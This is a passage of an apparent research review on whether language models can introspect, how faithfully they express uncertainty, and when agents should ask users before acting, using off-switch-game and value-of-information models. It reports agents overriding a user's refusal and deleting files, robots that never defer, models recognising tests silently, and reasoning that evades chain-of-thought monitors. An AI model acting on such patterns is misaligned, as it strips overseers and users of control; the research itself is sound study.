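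They also examined what each layer would have answered if it had been the last. With an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of the model's 64, then fell in the last two or three layers. The earlier layers therefore contained information about the injection that the final layers mostly kept out of the answer. Training may contribute to this. Lindsey found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in such exercises, and that variants trained not to decline requests did better. Models that had been through only the first stage of training gave many false alarms and did no better than chance overall. Later training was important in bringing out whatever ability the Claude models have to report an injection.

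The reports depended heavily on wording. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried 24 combinations of question and background document, and measured accuracy as the average of the rates of correct detections and correct denials, so guessing scores 50%. When the prompt correctly described the injection but included no document, accuracy was 50.1%. The best result, 84%, came from vaguely asking whether some concept seemed salient, after a passage of meaningless filler. Telling the model, falsely, that someone had retrained it towards a concept worked about as well as telling it the truth, which suggests it couldn't tell what had been done to it. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.9% when it was given the document that had helped Qwen.

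One of the controls also casts a little doubt on this result. Injections barely changed the answers to plain factual questions, but they shifted the answers to confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. In several conditions, the answers to confusing questions shifted more than the answers to the question about injection. Perhaps an injection shifts any answer the model is already unsure of.

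Stronger evidence comes from asking which of nine concepts had been injected. The researchers measured the mutual information between the injected concept X and the reported concept Y,

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))].

This measure is zero if the report is unrelated to the concept and log₂ 9, about 3.17 bits, if the report always identifies it. The best condition reached 1.66 bits. Accuracy varied widely between concepts. The model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but it never identified "cats" or "bread".

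### Noticing, or only reading out?

A sceptic can explain much of this without self-monitoring. Injecting "bread" makes a model more likely to write "bread" whatever the question, which may be why it names bread as its injected thought. Lindsey agrees that the naming is unsurprising once the model has said yes, it detects an injected thought, but that first answer still needs explaining.

Several models can detect an injected concept but often name the wrong one. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) replicates Lindsey's experiment in Qwen and Llama models and reports no false alarms in 30 control trials with Qwen and 50 with Llama. When these models detected an injection but misidentified the concept, "apple" was a common guess. It was also among the most common answers in Lindsey's experiment when a variant of Opus 4 claimed to detect a thought in trials without one.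 "Apple" seems to be a learned answer that models give when they have to name a thought but have no information about what it is.

*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) provides an even clearer case. It tested whether models that accept both images and text could distinguish what they had seen from what they had "thought". Qwen3-VL-8B reported an injection in 61% of trials with a concept vector, 9% with a random vector and none without a vector. But it named the right concept in only 3.3% of trials, compared with 8.7% when the injection was merely steering what it wrote. If the content were leaking straight into the report, we would expect the model to name the right concept without showing any sign of detecting the injection. Another model gave three false alarms in 972 trials. At best, it met the full standard of detecting the concept and attributing it to thought rather than sight for 38%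 of the concepts.

The concepts a model can detect also vary, and nobody has explained why. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports how often Google's Gemma3-27B detected each of 500 concepts. The average was 38.2%, but 55 concepts scored at least 90% and 63 scored zero. Gemma tended to detect vivid, concrete things such as garlic and scorpions and to miss abstract ones such as irony and karma, though it also missed pillows. Opus 4.1 had done best with abstract nouns such as justice and betrayal. An overall detection rate is therefore a poor guide to any particular state, and neither model's list of concepts includes uncertainty about someone's wishes.

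*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* addresses the read-out explanation by asking the model where a concept was injected. The model sees ten labelled words, and the researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none. The model has to answer with the label of the affected word, or "none". Injecting "bread" at the sixth word gives the model no obvious reason to write "6", so the concept's content alone can't supply the answer. The researchers score only the first token of the reply, so the model can't use its own text as a clue.

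Random guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. Averaged over six labelling schemes, Gemma-3-12B located 66% of the injections, Qwen3-4B 54% and LLaMA-3.1-8B 44%. These figures are favourable because the test used only the 300 concepts that had been easiest to locate in earlier trials. The models were less dependable in clean trials, where nothing was injected. LLaMA correctly answered "none" in 63% of these trials overall, and in only 13% when its labels were digits in a shuffled order.

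The study also identifies which attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, help produce the answers. One group in the middle layers, the gate heads, affected whether the model reported any change, while one or two router heads in a later layer helped select the position. The researchers tested the two groups separately by replacing heads' outputs with their outputs from a different run. When the gate heads' outputs came from a run with an injection at one word and the router heads' outputs came from a run with an injection at another, the model usually reported the position from the router heads' run. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their values from a clean run, the model reported positions less often, even though the router heads still carried the location. So a model can contain information about an injection without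 reporting it, and a separate step influences whether it reports that information.

This makes simple leakage an unlikely explanation of the localisation results, but it doesn't show what the gate heads respond to. Singh and colleagues think models may be noticing only that something is unusual. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is odd" are true in exactly the same trials, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model detected. Singh and colleagues therefore added a condition in which the prompt said that the model was obsessed with some concept and wanted to relate everything to it, but nothing was injected into its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but they frequently labelled these trials as injections too. Even when given a third option for manipulation through the text, they couldn't tell it apart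 from injection.

That result needs careful interpretation, because reading a prompt about an obsession with bread does put the concept of bread into the model's activations. A model that then reports an odd thought about bread is right about the thought but wrong about its source, and Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor could have this limitation. Their other argument doesn't depend on the experiment. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size could detect many injections, but nobody would call it self-awareness. Singh and colleagues therefore want evidence of a second-order process, one that represents the model's own states as states.

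The mechanistic study rejects this division and counts noticing an anomaly as introspective access if the report is grounded, internal and not a direct translation of the change. The disagreement is partly about what to call introspection, but it also matters in practice. An agent that writes "I am not sure" whenever its state is unusual might do so because of an odd file name, a garbled instruction or real doubt about whether someone needs their logs. The statement would depend on the agent's internal state in all three cases, but it would describe that state correctly only when the agent was in real doubt.

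*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tested eight models, and none distinguished real interventions from sham ones or from random changes of comparable effect. The method can detect this ability, since it registered a strong signal from a model trained to report interventions. Different prompts may explain some of the conflict with the positive studies, since prompts strongly affected Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results. But if the ability depends on how the question is worded, people can't rely on it when an agent pauses to ask them something.

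### Does a model know more about itself than an outsider could?

A model can report its own state correctly without any special access to it. For example, an agent might say it is unsure about the log files because files with names like these usually leave it unsure. Anyone who knew the names and had watched the agent for a while could have said the same. Song and colleagues (2025) therefore count a process as introspection only if it yields information about the model's states more reliably than any process that an outsider with no special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less. Lindsey quotes this definition with approval.

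Binder and colleagues seemed to find that models have an advantage in predicting themselves. They trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and these models did better than others trained to predict the same behaviour. Song and colleagues, however, found that models predict other models better the more similar they are, and that a model has no advantage in predicting itself beyond what this similarity would give it. In Lindsey's reading of the two studies, models do predict themselves better, because the predicting model and the predicted model have the same learned concepts, but neither study shows a model examining its own processing.

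Singh and colleagues applied the same kind of comparison to two studies that had reported introspection. In the first, Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to the model's activations, showed the model some labeled examples, and asked it to label new ones. The model did well, but so did a simple classifier that used only the words as they enter the model, before any layer processes them. When Singh and colleagues based the labels on an arbitrary pattern of activations unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the most common label.

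The second study, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, examined conflicts between what a model had learned and a claim in its prompt, such as that the capital of France is Rome. Models had to predict how strongly they held each belief. A classifier given only the words "France" and "Rome", with no sign that there was a conflict, correctly predicted the strength of Llama-3-70B's original belief in 50% of cases, while the model itself did so in 46%. For Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 57% and 48%. The models may have been relying on something as simple as how common the words are.

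Some self-knowledge seems hard for an outsider to match. Lindsey reports that Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices using randomly generated weights, such as how much one attribute should count against another. The models could then state those weights accurately without seeing their own choices. Singh and colleagues note that this could still be stored knowledge about how the model behaves in general. If so, an agent could be reliable when it says "I usually check before deleting" but not when it says "I am uncertain about these files now", and the two statements would need different evidence.

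### Reading activations without asking the model

Anthropic's research suggests that self-reports are so patchy partly because models can report some internal representations better than others. *A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a small set of activation patterns in Claude, each linked to a word, that the model can report more readily than its other internal representations when asked what it is thinking about. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compare this set with the small part of human brain activity that people can put into words. If they are right, the question about the log files becomes whether the agent's uncertainty is among the patterns it can readily report. The uncertainty could influence what the agent does even if the agent can't report it.

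Researchers can also study a model's activations directly instead of relying on its account of itself. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have carried much of the information. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model's activations represented a situation as a test although its text never mentioned one. The researchers supported these findings with other methods. Such checks matter because the training rewards reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions, so a description may be wrong in places and still work well enough for the second copy.

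The need for such tools is growing. Lindsey (2026) reported in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but its team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. So for now they can't serve as a final check on whether an agent's "I am not sure" is true.

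### The same answer six times out of ten

Uncertainty is easier to study than most internal states because researchers can estimate it without examining the model's activations. They can ask the model the same question repeatedly and measure how much its answers vary, as they can with an agent's choices about log files.

Say a user asks a model when a bridge opened, and it replies, "I am certain that it opened in 1932." Asked the same question in ten fresh conversations, the model answers 1932 six times, 1931 twice, and 1934 and 1929 once each. By this measure, its internal confidence in 1932 is 0.6. Its words suggest a confidence close to 1, so they are unfaithful to its internal uncertainty by about 0.4, even if the bridge did open in 1932.

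Calibration differs because it compares stated confidence with the facts. A model might say "I am certain" about each of a hundred bridges, while its software always shows the user the most frequent of ten answers. If 98 of the answers shown are right, the model's statements are well calibrated, even though its own answers vary far more than "certain" implies. A second model might say it is 60% sure each time and repeat its answer in six of ten samples, but be right about only 30 of the hundred bridges. It would describe its internal uncertainty faithfully but be badly calibrated. A third model that gave the same wrong date every time and said it was certain would also be faithful by this measure, but it would mislead a user who trusted it.

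Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measured the match between words and internal uncertainty on a large scale. They split a response into separate assertions. In "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", for instance, the first assertion is firm and the second is hedged. A language model, Gemini-2.0-Flash, scored how decisively the response expressed each assertion, from 0 to 1. The researchers then generated 20 more responses to the same question and had Gemini judge whether each one supported the assertion. A response that supported it scored 1, one that contradicted it scored 0 and one that didn't address it scored 0.5. The average is the model's internal confidence in the assertion. For a response with N assertions, the score is

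F = 1 − (1/N) Σ |decisiveness − internal confidence|.

If a response states two facts with complete decisiveness, and the model's internal confidence is 1 for the first and 0.6 for the second, then F = 1 − (0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.8.

Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on 10 question sets covering subjects such as general knowledge, mathematics and science. The models largely failed to express their internal uncertainty faithfully, and a general instruction to express uncertainty helped only a little. Existing methods for improving calibration could make those expressions less faithful. For example, training the third imaginary model to hedge about its bridges would improve its calibration, but its words would no longer match its answers, which never vary.

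The measurements have weak points. Gemini's ratings of decisiveness are rough, correlating with people's at about 0.67. The researchers also chose to measure uncertainty by repeated answers partly because other methods matched the models' wording poorly in early trials. That choice should favour the models, which makes their poor results more convincing. More importantly, F can be high even when the wording doesn't depend on the uncertainty. If a model's internal confidence is always either 0.5 or 0.7 and it always says "probably", at a decisiveness of 0.6, its average score is 0.9, but users can't tell from the wording which answers are less certain. A high average is good evidence of faithfulness only if the wording also gets firmer as internal confidence rises and weaker as it falls.

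The remedy, also called MetaFaith, changes only the instructions. One language model writes prompts based on strategies that people use to reflect on their own thinking. These prompts instruct the tested model to consider how sure it is and to express this in its answer. Faithfulness improved by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the new responses to those from a simpler prompt 83% of the time. As with the hidden detections in Qwen, the models seem to have had information about their own states that they didn't express until they were prompted in the right way. Alternatively, the prompts may have led models to hedge about subjects where hedging is usually appropriate, which would raise the score without any introspection.

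Other research supports the idea that a model's sense of knowing something can come from a source other than the knowledge itself. Lindsey describes a case study in which he and his colleagues found that a model appeared to use separate mechanisms for recognising whether it knew of a person or thing and for retrieving facts about it. People can similarly mistake familiarity for memory. A model could sound confident because it recognises a name, and then retrieve the wrong fact.

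### Forecasting success

It is often useful for an agent to predict whether it can do a task before attempting it. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks, and separately had them try. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most tended to give higher estimates for the tasks they solved than for those they failed. AUROC measures this tendency as the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. It does not measure overconfidence. A model that solved half the tasks, and estimated 90% for each of those and 80% for each of the rest, would have a perfect AUROC of 1 but would be far too confident, because its average estimate would be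 85%.

Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although the Claude models showed a trend of improvement. Barkan and colleagues then tested whether experience would help. They offered each model nine contracts in sequence, which paid a dollar if the model solved a task and cost it a dollar if it failed. A model that thinks its chance of success is p expects to earn p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars, so it should accept whenever p is above one half, unless it dislikes risk. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

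The models saw the results of their earlier contracts, but they kept forecasting a more than 50% chance of success even as they failed about half the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. This was mainly because it became more cautious, as it did not get better at picking out the tasks it could do. GPT 4.1 kept accepting contracts and made almost no profit.

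All the models' decisions were roughly rational given their own forecasts. A model that gave itself a higher chance of success was more willing to bet on it, which suggests that stated confidence reflects the estimate a model acts on. This evidence is limited because the experiment asked for both a forecast and a decision on every contract, so a model may have been staying consistent with a number it had just written. Overconfidence alone does not make a forecast unfaithful. A model that reports a 90% chance may be accurately reporting the estimate that guides its choices, even if that estimate is wrong.

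In the last experiment, ten models worked on 500 longer software tasks with up to 70 tool calls each, and gave a new forecast after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure after finishing than they had been at the first step, and models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others. The newest models tested, GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, have since been superseded, and Barkan and colleagues warned that calibration could improve quickly in later models. For these ten, at least, a long time spent working in a folder would be a poor reason to trust an agent's confidence about what to do with the files.

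## When does asking make sense for an uncertain agent?

An agent might be 90% sure that a user wants some old log files deleted. Whether it should ask first also depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much the question would bother the user. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, combines these considerations into a standard for judging an agent's questions. An agent could meet this standard without doing any calculation. Neth (2025) acknowledges in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to such decision rules. But if uncertainty about the user's wishes makes an agent ask, how often it asks should vary roughly as the theory recommends.

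### What a question is worth

Let p be the chance that the user wants the action, B the benefit if they do, L the loss if they don't, and c the cost of a question to the user. Leaving the files alone is worth 0. On average, the other two options are worth

acting: pB − (1 − p)L

asking: pB − c.

The second line assumes that the user answers correctly and the agent obeys. The user then gets the benefit after a "yes", avoids the loss after a "no", and bears c either way. Asking is better than acting when (1 − p)L is greater than c, and better than doing nothing when pB is greater than c.

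Suppose p = 0.9, B = 10 and c = 1. If the logs are irreplaceable and L is 50, acting is worth 9 − 5 = 4 and asking is worth 9 − 1 = 8, so the agent should ask. If the user could recreate the logs with a little work and L is only 5, acting is worth 9 − 0.5 = 8.5 and asking is still worth 8, so the agent should delete them. The agent is equally sure in both cases, so a rule such as "ask when less than 95% sure" would get one of them wrong.

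Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, object to confidence thresholds for this reason. They use a more general definition, which also covers information questions with several possible answers:

value of a question = Σ P(answer) × V(after that answer) − V(now),

where V is the expected value of the best available action. The agent should ask only if the result exceeds c. For the log files, it comes to whichever is smaller, pB or (1 − p)L. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash estimate the probabilities, then applied the rule to guessing games in which identifying an animal earned 1 point and diagnosing a disease earned 10. When questions were cheap, the rule achieved a score of 14.14, against 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. Their method imposed the calculation on the models, so this result doesn't show that models weigh the stakes when left to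 themselves.

The two conditions for asking can also be written as a range:

c/B < p < 1 − c/L.

The agent should ask when p is between 10% and 98% if the logs are irreplaceable, or between 10% and 80% if they are replaceable. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes a working program with two such thresholds. LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email software, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something based on each message. It did nothing when the probability was low, opened the calendar when it was high, and asked the user when it was in between. Users could set the thresholds themselves without putting a value on any outcome.

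LookOut's questions therefore depended on an internal estimate by design, although the way it responded to users was scripted. In one mode, an animated character asked the question. It nodded and disappeared if the user said no, and made an apologetic gesture if the user was too busy to reply.

### If the answer changes nothing

So far, a "no" has always stopped the agent. Now let q be the chance that it goes ahead anyway. Asking is then worth

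pB − q(1 − p)L − c.

With the irreplaceable logs, the value of asking is 8 − 5q. An agent that ignores one refusal in five (q = 0.2) gets 7 from asking, compared with 4 from acting at once. Asking is better than acting only when q is below 0.8. At q = 1, asking yields 3, which is c less than acting at once, because the user is interrupted and the agent deletes the files regardless of the answer.

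A question has no decision value if its answer cannot change what the agent does. An agent's behavior after a refusal is therefore evidence about why it asked. If an agent regularly deletes files after users say no, it was not asking to find out what they wanted, and it more likely asked because of a learned pattern or a written instruction. A single override is much weaker evidence, because the agent may have misread the reply or learned something new since asking, and a question can be worth asking even if the agent sometimes ignores the answer.

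Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximises expected value cannot expect to do worse by getting free information. Neth quotes the philosopher Brian Skyrms's observation that the proof assumes the decision maker is certain to update correctly on the information and then choose the best action. An agent that doubted whether it would act on the user's answer would have less reason to ask.

### The Off-Switch Game

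Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, applied this kind of reasoning to whether a machine would let people switch it off. In their model, a robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot tries to do what is best for the human but doesn't know U, the action's value to them. The human does know U and, if rational, allows the action only when U is not negative. The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is

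Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] P(U < 0)}.

The first term is the expected benefit, pB in the folder example, and the second is the expected loss, (1 − p)L. So Δ is the value of a question before subtracting any downside of asking. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Since waiting has no downside in this game, even a slightly uncertain robot should always wait.

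That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that asking has no downside. Neth discusses an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, in which an AI assistant, Rob, could book an expensive hotel for Alice. If the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking at once is worth 10 on average and asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, Rob is 90% sure that she wants the hotel, and asking is worth 40.5 against 40 for booking at once. In that second case, booking at once would be better if the question made Alice even one unit worse off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that when sending messages lowers the payoff, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a rational human.

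The case for asking also depends on the human being rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and note that it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. If the robot is certain what the human wants, it should wait only if the human is rational. It never does better by consulting someone who answers at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the model to any decision an agent could hand to a person. In the extended model, the choice depends on how confident the agent is in its own judgement and in the person's.

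Suppose the user gives the wrong answer a fraction e of the time. Asking about the irreplaceable logs is then worth 8 − 14e, so it beats acting only if e is below about 29%. The margin for error is much smaller in the second hotel example. If Rob misheard 2% of Alice's answers, asking would be worth about 39.7, so Rob should book without consulting her.

Users may also err more often by approving than by refusing. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) warns that people often grant too many permissions when prompts overwhelm them. Asking is useless if the user approves everything, just as it is if the agent ignores every refusal. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants chose "ask" for most of the standing rules they set, and then approved many actions that went beyond their original requests. Some of those approvals may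 have been sensible, since people can want things they didn't think to request. But if frequent questions make users careless, each question makes the answers to later ones less useful.

Even a perfectly rational user may not know enough to give a good answer. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example about deleting files. The user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows whether its deletion code is of the legacy or the modern type. Running the code has these payoffs:

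| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0. If the assistant always asks, without saying which code it has, the user should approve only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The best policy is to run legacy code without asking and to ask about modern code, which averages 1.75. The assistant is equally uncertain about the version in both cases, so running legacy code without asking is not a sign of confidence. If it could say which code it had, asking every time would average 2. Similarly, "These logs cover the week your website crashed. Shall I delete them?" may be worth asking even when "Shall I delete the old log files?" isn't.

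### When the decision belongs to the user

If p is 1, acting is worth B and asking is worth B − c, so by this calculation the agent should never ask. But a secretary who knows that their employer will accept an invitation may still lack permission to accept it for them. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a set of test scenarios for agents, treats permission as a separate reason to ask, which can remain even when the agent knows every fact. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) likewise lists human authority and clarification of intent as different reasons for involving a person. Based on software practitioners' accounts of their own decisions, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for.

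It seems better to treat authority as a constraint that rules out some actions until the user approves them than to add a penalty A to the model for acting without authority. With the penalty, asking would beat acting when (1 − p)L + A exceeds c, which could justify a question even at p = 1. But if the user were busy enough, c would outweigh the penalty and the user would lose the right to decide. A constraint avoids this, though we still have to work out which decisions the user has already delegated. "Tidy this folder" surely covers some deletions and not others, and we can't determine which from p, B and L.

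How much weight a refusal carries also depends on which of the two reasons the agent had for asking. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the user wants the logs deleted, and the user's answers are wrong 10% of the time. A "no" lowers the agent's estimate to 50%. If L is 50, deleting the files is now worth −20, so the agent should obey. If L is 5, deleting them is still worth 2.5, so an agent that treated the refusal only as evidence would go ahead. That agent would also have had no reason to ask, since neither answer would have stopped it. If the decision belongs to the user, the agent should obey the "no" even when it has good reason to think it is a mistake.

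An agent can therefore have good reason to ask permission even when it is certain of the answer. In that case, "I am not sure you still need these files" would be a false reason for asking, and "These are your files, so I need your approval" would be a better one.

### Predictions

If uncertainty drives an agent's questions, it should ask more often when it is less sure what the user wants, when the stakes are higher, and when the action is harder to reverse, and less often when interruptions are more disruptive. The following cases all use B = 10.

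| Case | p | L | c | Acting | Asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaceable logs | 0.9 | 5 | 1 | 8.5 | 8 | Act |
| Replaceable logs, less certainty | 0.7 | 5 | 1 | 5.5 | 6 | Ask |
| Irreplaceable logs | 0.9 | 50 | 1 | 4 | 8 | Ask |
| Irreplaceable logs, near certainty | 0.99 | 50 | 1 | 9.4 | 8.9 | Act |
| Irreplaceable logs, busy user | 0.9 | 50 | 6 | 4 | 3 | Act |

Stakes and irreversibility both affect whether an agent should ask by changing L. Pochampally gives the example of a thumbnail image that an agent can either move to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, or delete permanently. A mistake is far worse in the second case, even though the file is the same.

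Greater doubt favours asking only up to a point, because once p falls below c/B the agent should leave the files alone without asking. The stakes matter less as the agent becomes more certain, because the model multiplies L by 1 − p. An agent that asks before every permanent deletion, however sure it is, must have some other reason for asking, such as a habit, a rule or the user's authority over the decision.

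In the last row, a 10% risk of destroying irreplaceable files comes out better than bothering someone only because the agent has to choose immediately. Horvitz suggests deferring an action until it will be less distracting, and an agent could finish sorting the photographs and then ask about the logs. The theories reviewed in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) all imply that a question's value depends on when the agent asks it.

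The burden of a question also depends on its content. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) scores this burden as one point per question, plus up to one more if the question is hard to read and up to one more if it is avoidable, for instance because the agent could look up the answer. Limiting eight models to between one and three questions per customer-service task reduced the burden by 36–73%, while the agents kept 86–94% of the reward they had earned with unlimited questions, so many of the extra questions must have added little. The limit exempts mandatory confirmations, which makes sense if getting the user's authorization is a separate reason to ask. Looking things up can't replace the user's approval. An agent may find that a shop has a larger size in stock, but that doesn't show that the customer wants to exchange what they bought.

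Agents may not behave as the decision model predicts. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models and found that they rarely asked for clarification by default. The models in Pochampally's scenarios varied widely in how they responded to stakes and irreversibility. Even an agent that followed the rule perfectly could ask too little, because it can use only its own estimate of p. Barkan and colleagues found that models overestimated their chances of completing tasks, and an agent could be just as overconfident about a user's wishes. If it put p at 0.99 when the true figure was 0.9, it would delete the irreplaceable logs without asking, expecting a value of 9.4 but getting 4 on average.

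## Do agents ask when they are uncertain?

If uncertainty makes an agent ask questions, it should ask more often as its uncertainty grows. To check this, researchers need a task where they can measure both how uncertain the model is and whether it asks. This is hard when an agent works in a real folder, because nobody has a complete list of what the user might want. It is much easier in a game where the model has to work out which of a few objects a person is describing.

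### Three coloured grids

Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, used descriptions from a two-player game in which both players see three grids of nine coloured squares. The speaker describes one grid, for example "Bottom left is bright pink", and the listener has to pick it out. The game is harder when the grids have similar colours. Human listeners were right 92% of the time.

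The researchers gave the listener's role to three models that accept images. Each model first answered five times without being able to ask for clarification, and the researchers measured its internal confidence as the share of answers that matched the most common one. They then ran the models again with an instruction to ask for clarification when uncertain. If asking depended on uncertainty, the models should have asked mostly where their five earlier answers had disagreed.

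| | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of descriptions it asked about | 13% | 24% |
| Earlier accuracy, all descriptions | 91% | 71% |
| Earlier accuracy, descriptions it asked about | 71% | 63% |
| Internal confidence, all descriptions | 99% | 92% |
| Internal confidence, descriptions it asked about | 96% | 87% |

GPT-5-mini did fairly well, asking about 6% of the easiest descriptions and 17% of the harder ones. It was also more likely to ask about descriptions it had previously got wrong. A rough calculation suggests that it asked about roughly 40% of those and roughly 10% of the ones it had got right. Even so, 71% of its questions concerned descriptions it had identified correctly without help. Qwen2.5-VL-72B asked about roughly a quarter of the descriptions at every level of difficulty. A smaller Qwen model almost never asked, although it was right only about half the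 time.

The link between questions and internal confidence is weak for both models in the table. GPT-5-mini's five answers almost always agreed, so there was very little variation in confidence to compare with its questions. It may have been uncertain in ways that five samples were too few to reveal. Or it may have learned to ask when colours look alike, which would also make it ask more about the harder grids.

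Even a well-timed question may not help. One of the researchers inspected 116 of Qwen2.5-VL-72B's questions and judged only 42% of them relevant to the task. Others were generic, such as "Could you please clarify which grid you are referring to?" When the researcher answered the questions, the model's confidence on those items rose from 87% to 90%, but its accuracy fell from 78% to 74%. If uncertainty did prompt these questions, the model was poor at requesting useful information or at using the answers.

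### Uncertain but silent

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied a similar problem in a puzzle. A person sees a target pattern of four pieces and tells a model which pieces to place. The model sees 24 pieces but not the target, so "the pink spiral piece" may fit two of them.

The probabilities the model gave to its own choices were nearly useless as a measure of uncertainty. They averaged 97%, while only 53% of the placements were right. The researchers got better results by separately asking the model to divide its belief among the candidate pieces. They summarised the answer by its entropy,

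H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to piece i. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and rises as its belief spreads out. When the instructions went from over-specified to vague, it rose from 1.29 to 2.77, which is like going from an even choice among about four pieces to an even choice among sixteen. The error rate rose from 0% to 77%.

So the stated uncertainty increased when it should have. But when the researchers made the other pieces easier to confuse with the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50% and the stated uncertainty barely changed. The models seem to have based their stated uncertainty on how vague the instruction was, which anyone could judge from the instruction alone, and not on how likely they were to pick the wrong piece.

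GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 also rarely asked for clarification. GPT-4.1 asked on 3.5% of the instructions and GPT-5 on 16.7%. On most of the turns where their stated uncertainty was highest, the models placed a piece instead of asking. So an agent that can ask, and would say it is uncertain if questioned, may still act without asking.

Poelitz and colleagues also tested what would happen if models did express their doubts. In a study with 210 people, each participant judged recorded moves under one of five conditions, four of which hid the board. Participants who could not see the board and read only the model's ordinary messages accepted 78% of the wrong placements and could not tell them from the right ones. For another group that could not see the board, the researchers added a precise description of the chosen piece to each message, and an expression of uncertainty to messages about moves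 they knew were wrong. This group accepted only 36% of the wrong placements and still accepted 74% of the right ones. But when the model's own entropy determined which messages got a hedge, people deferred to the hedges without making better decisions. Hedges help readers only if they appear on the right messages, and the model's stated uncertainty was a poor guide to which messages those were.

### Doubt about the request and doubt about the action

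An agent shopping for a shirt might hesitate because the shop sells forty similar ones, or because the user didn't give a size. Asking the user helps much more in the second case. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) therefore has the agent report two numbers at every step. The first is its confidence that the next action will help complete the task. The second is its uncertainty about whether the user has fully specified the goal, from 0 for a complete request to 1 for one that lacks critical details. If the second number reaches a set threshold, a fixed rule replaces the agent's action with a request for clarification.

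Matsnev tested this on shopping tasks and simulated household tasks, leaving out necessary details in half of them. The score combines precision P, the share of the agent's questions that concerned incomplete requests, with recall R, the share of incomplete requests that it asked about:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

On the household tasks, the method with two numbers had an average F1 73% higher than a prompt that elicited a single confidence number, across five models including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v3.2. Its F1 was 36% higher than that of a version of the single-number prompt that also kept the agent's earlier confidence reports in view. On the shopping tasks, the method with two numbers did best for every model.

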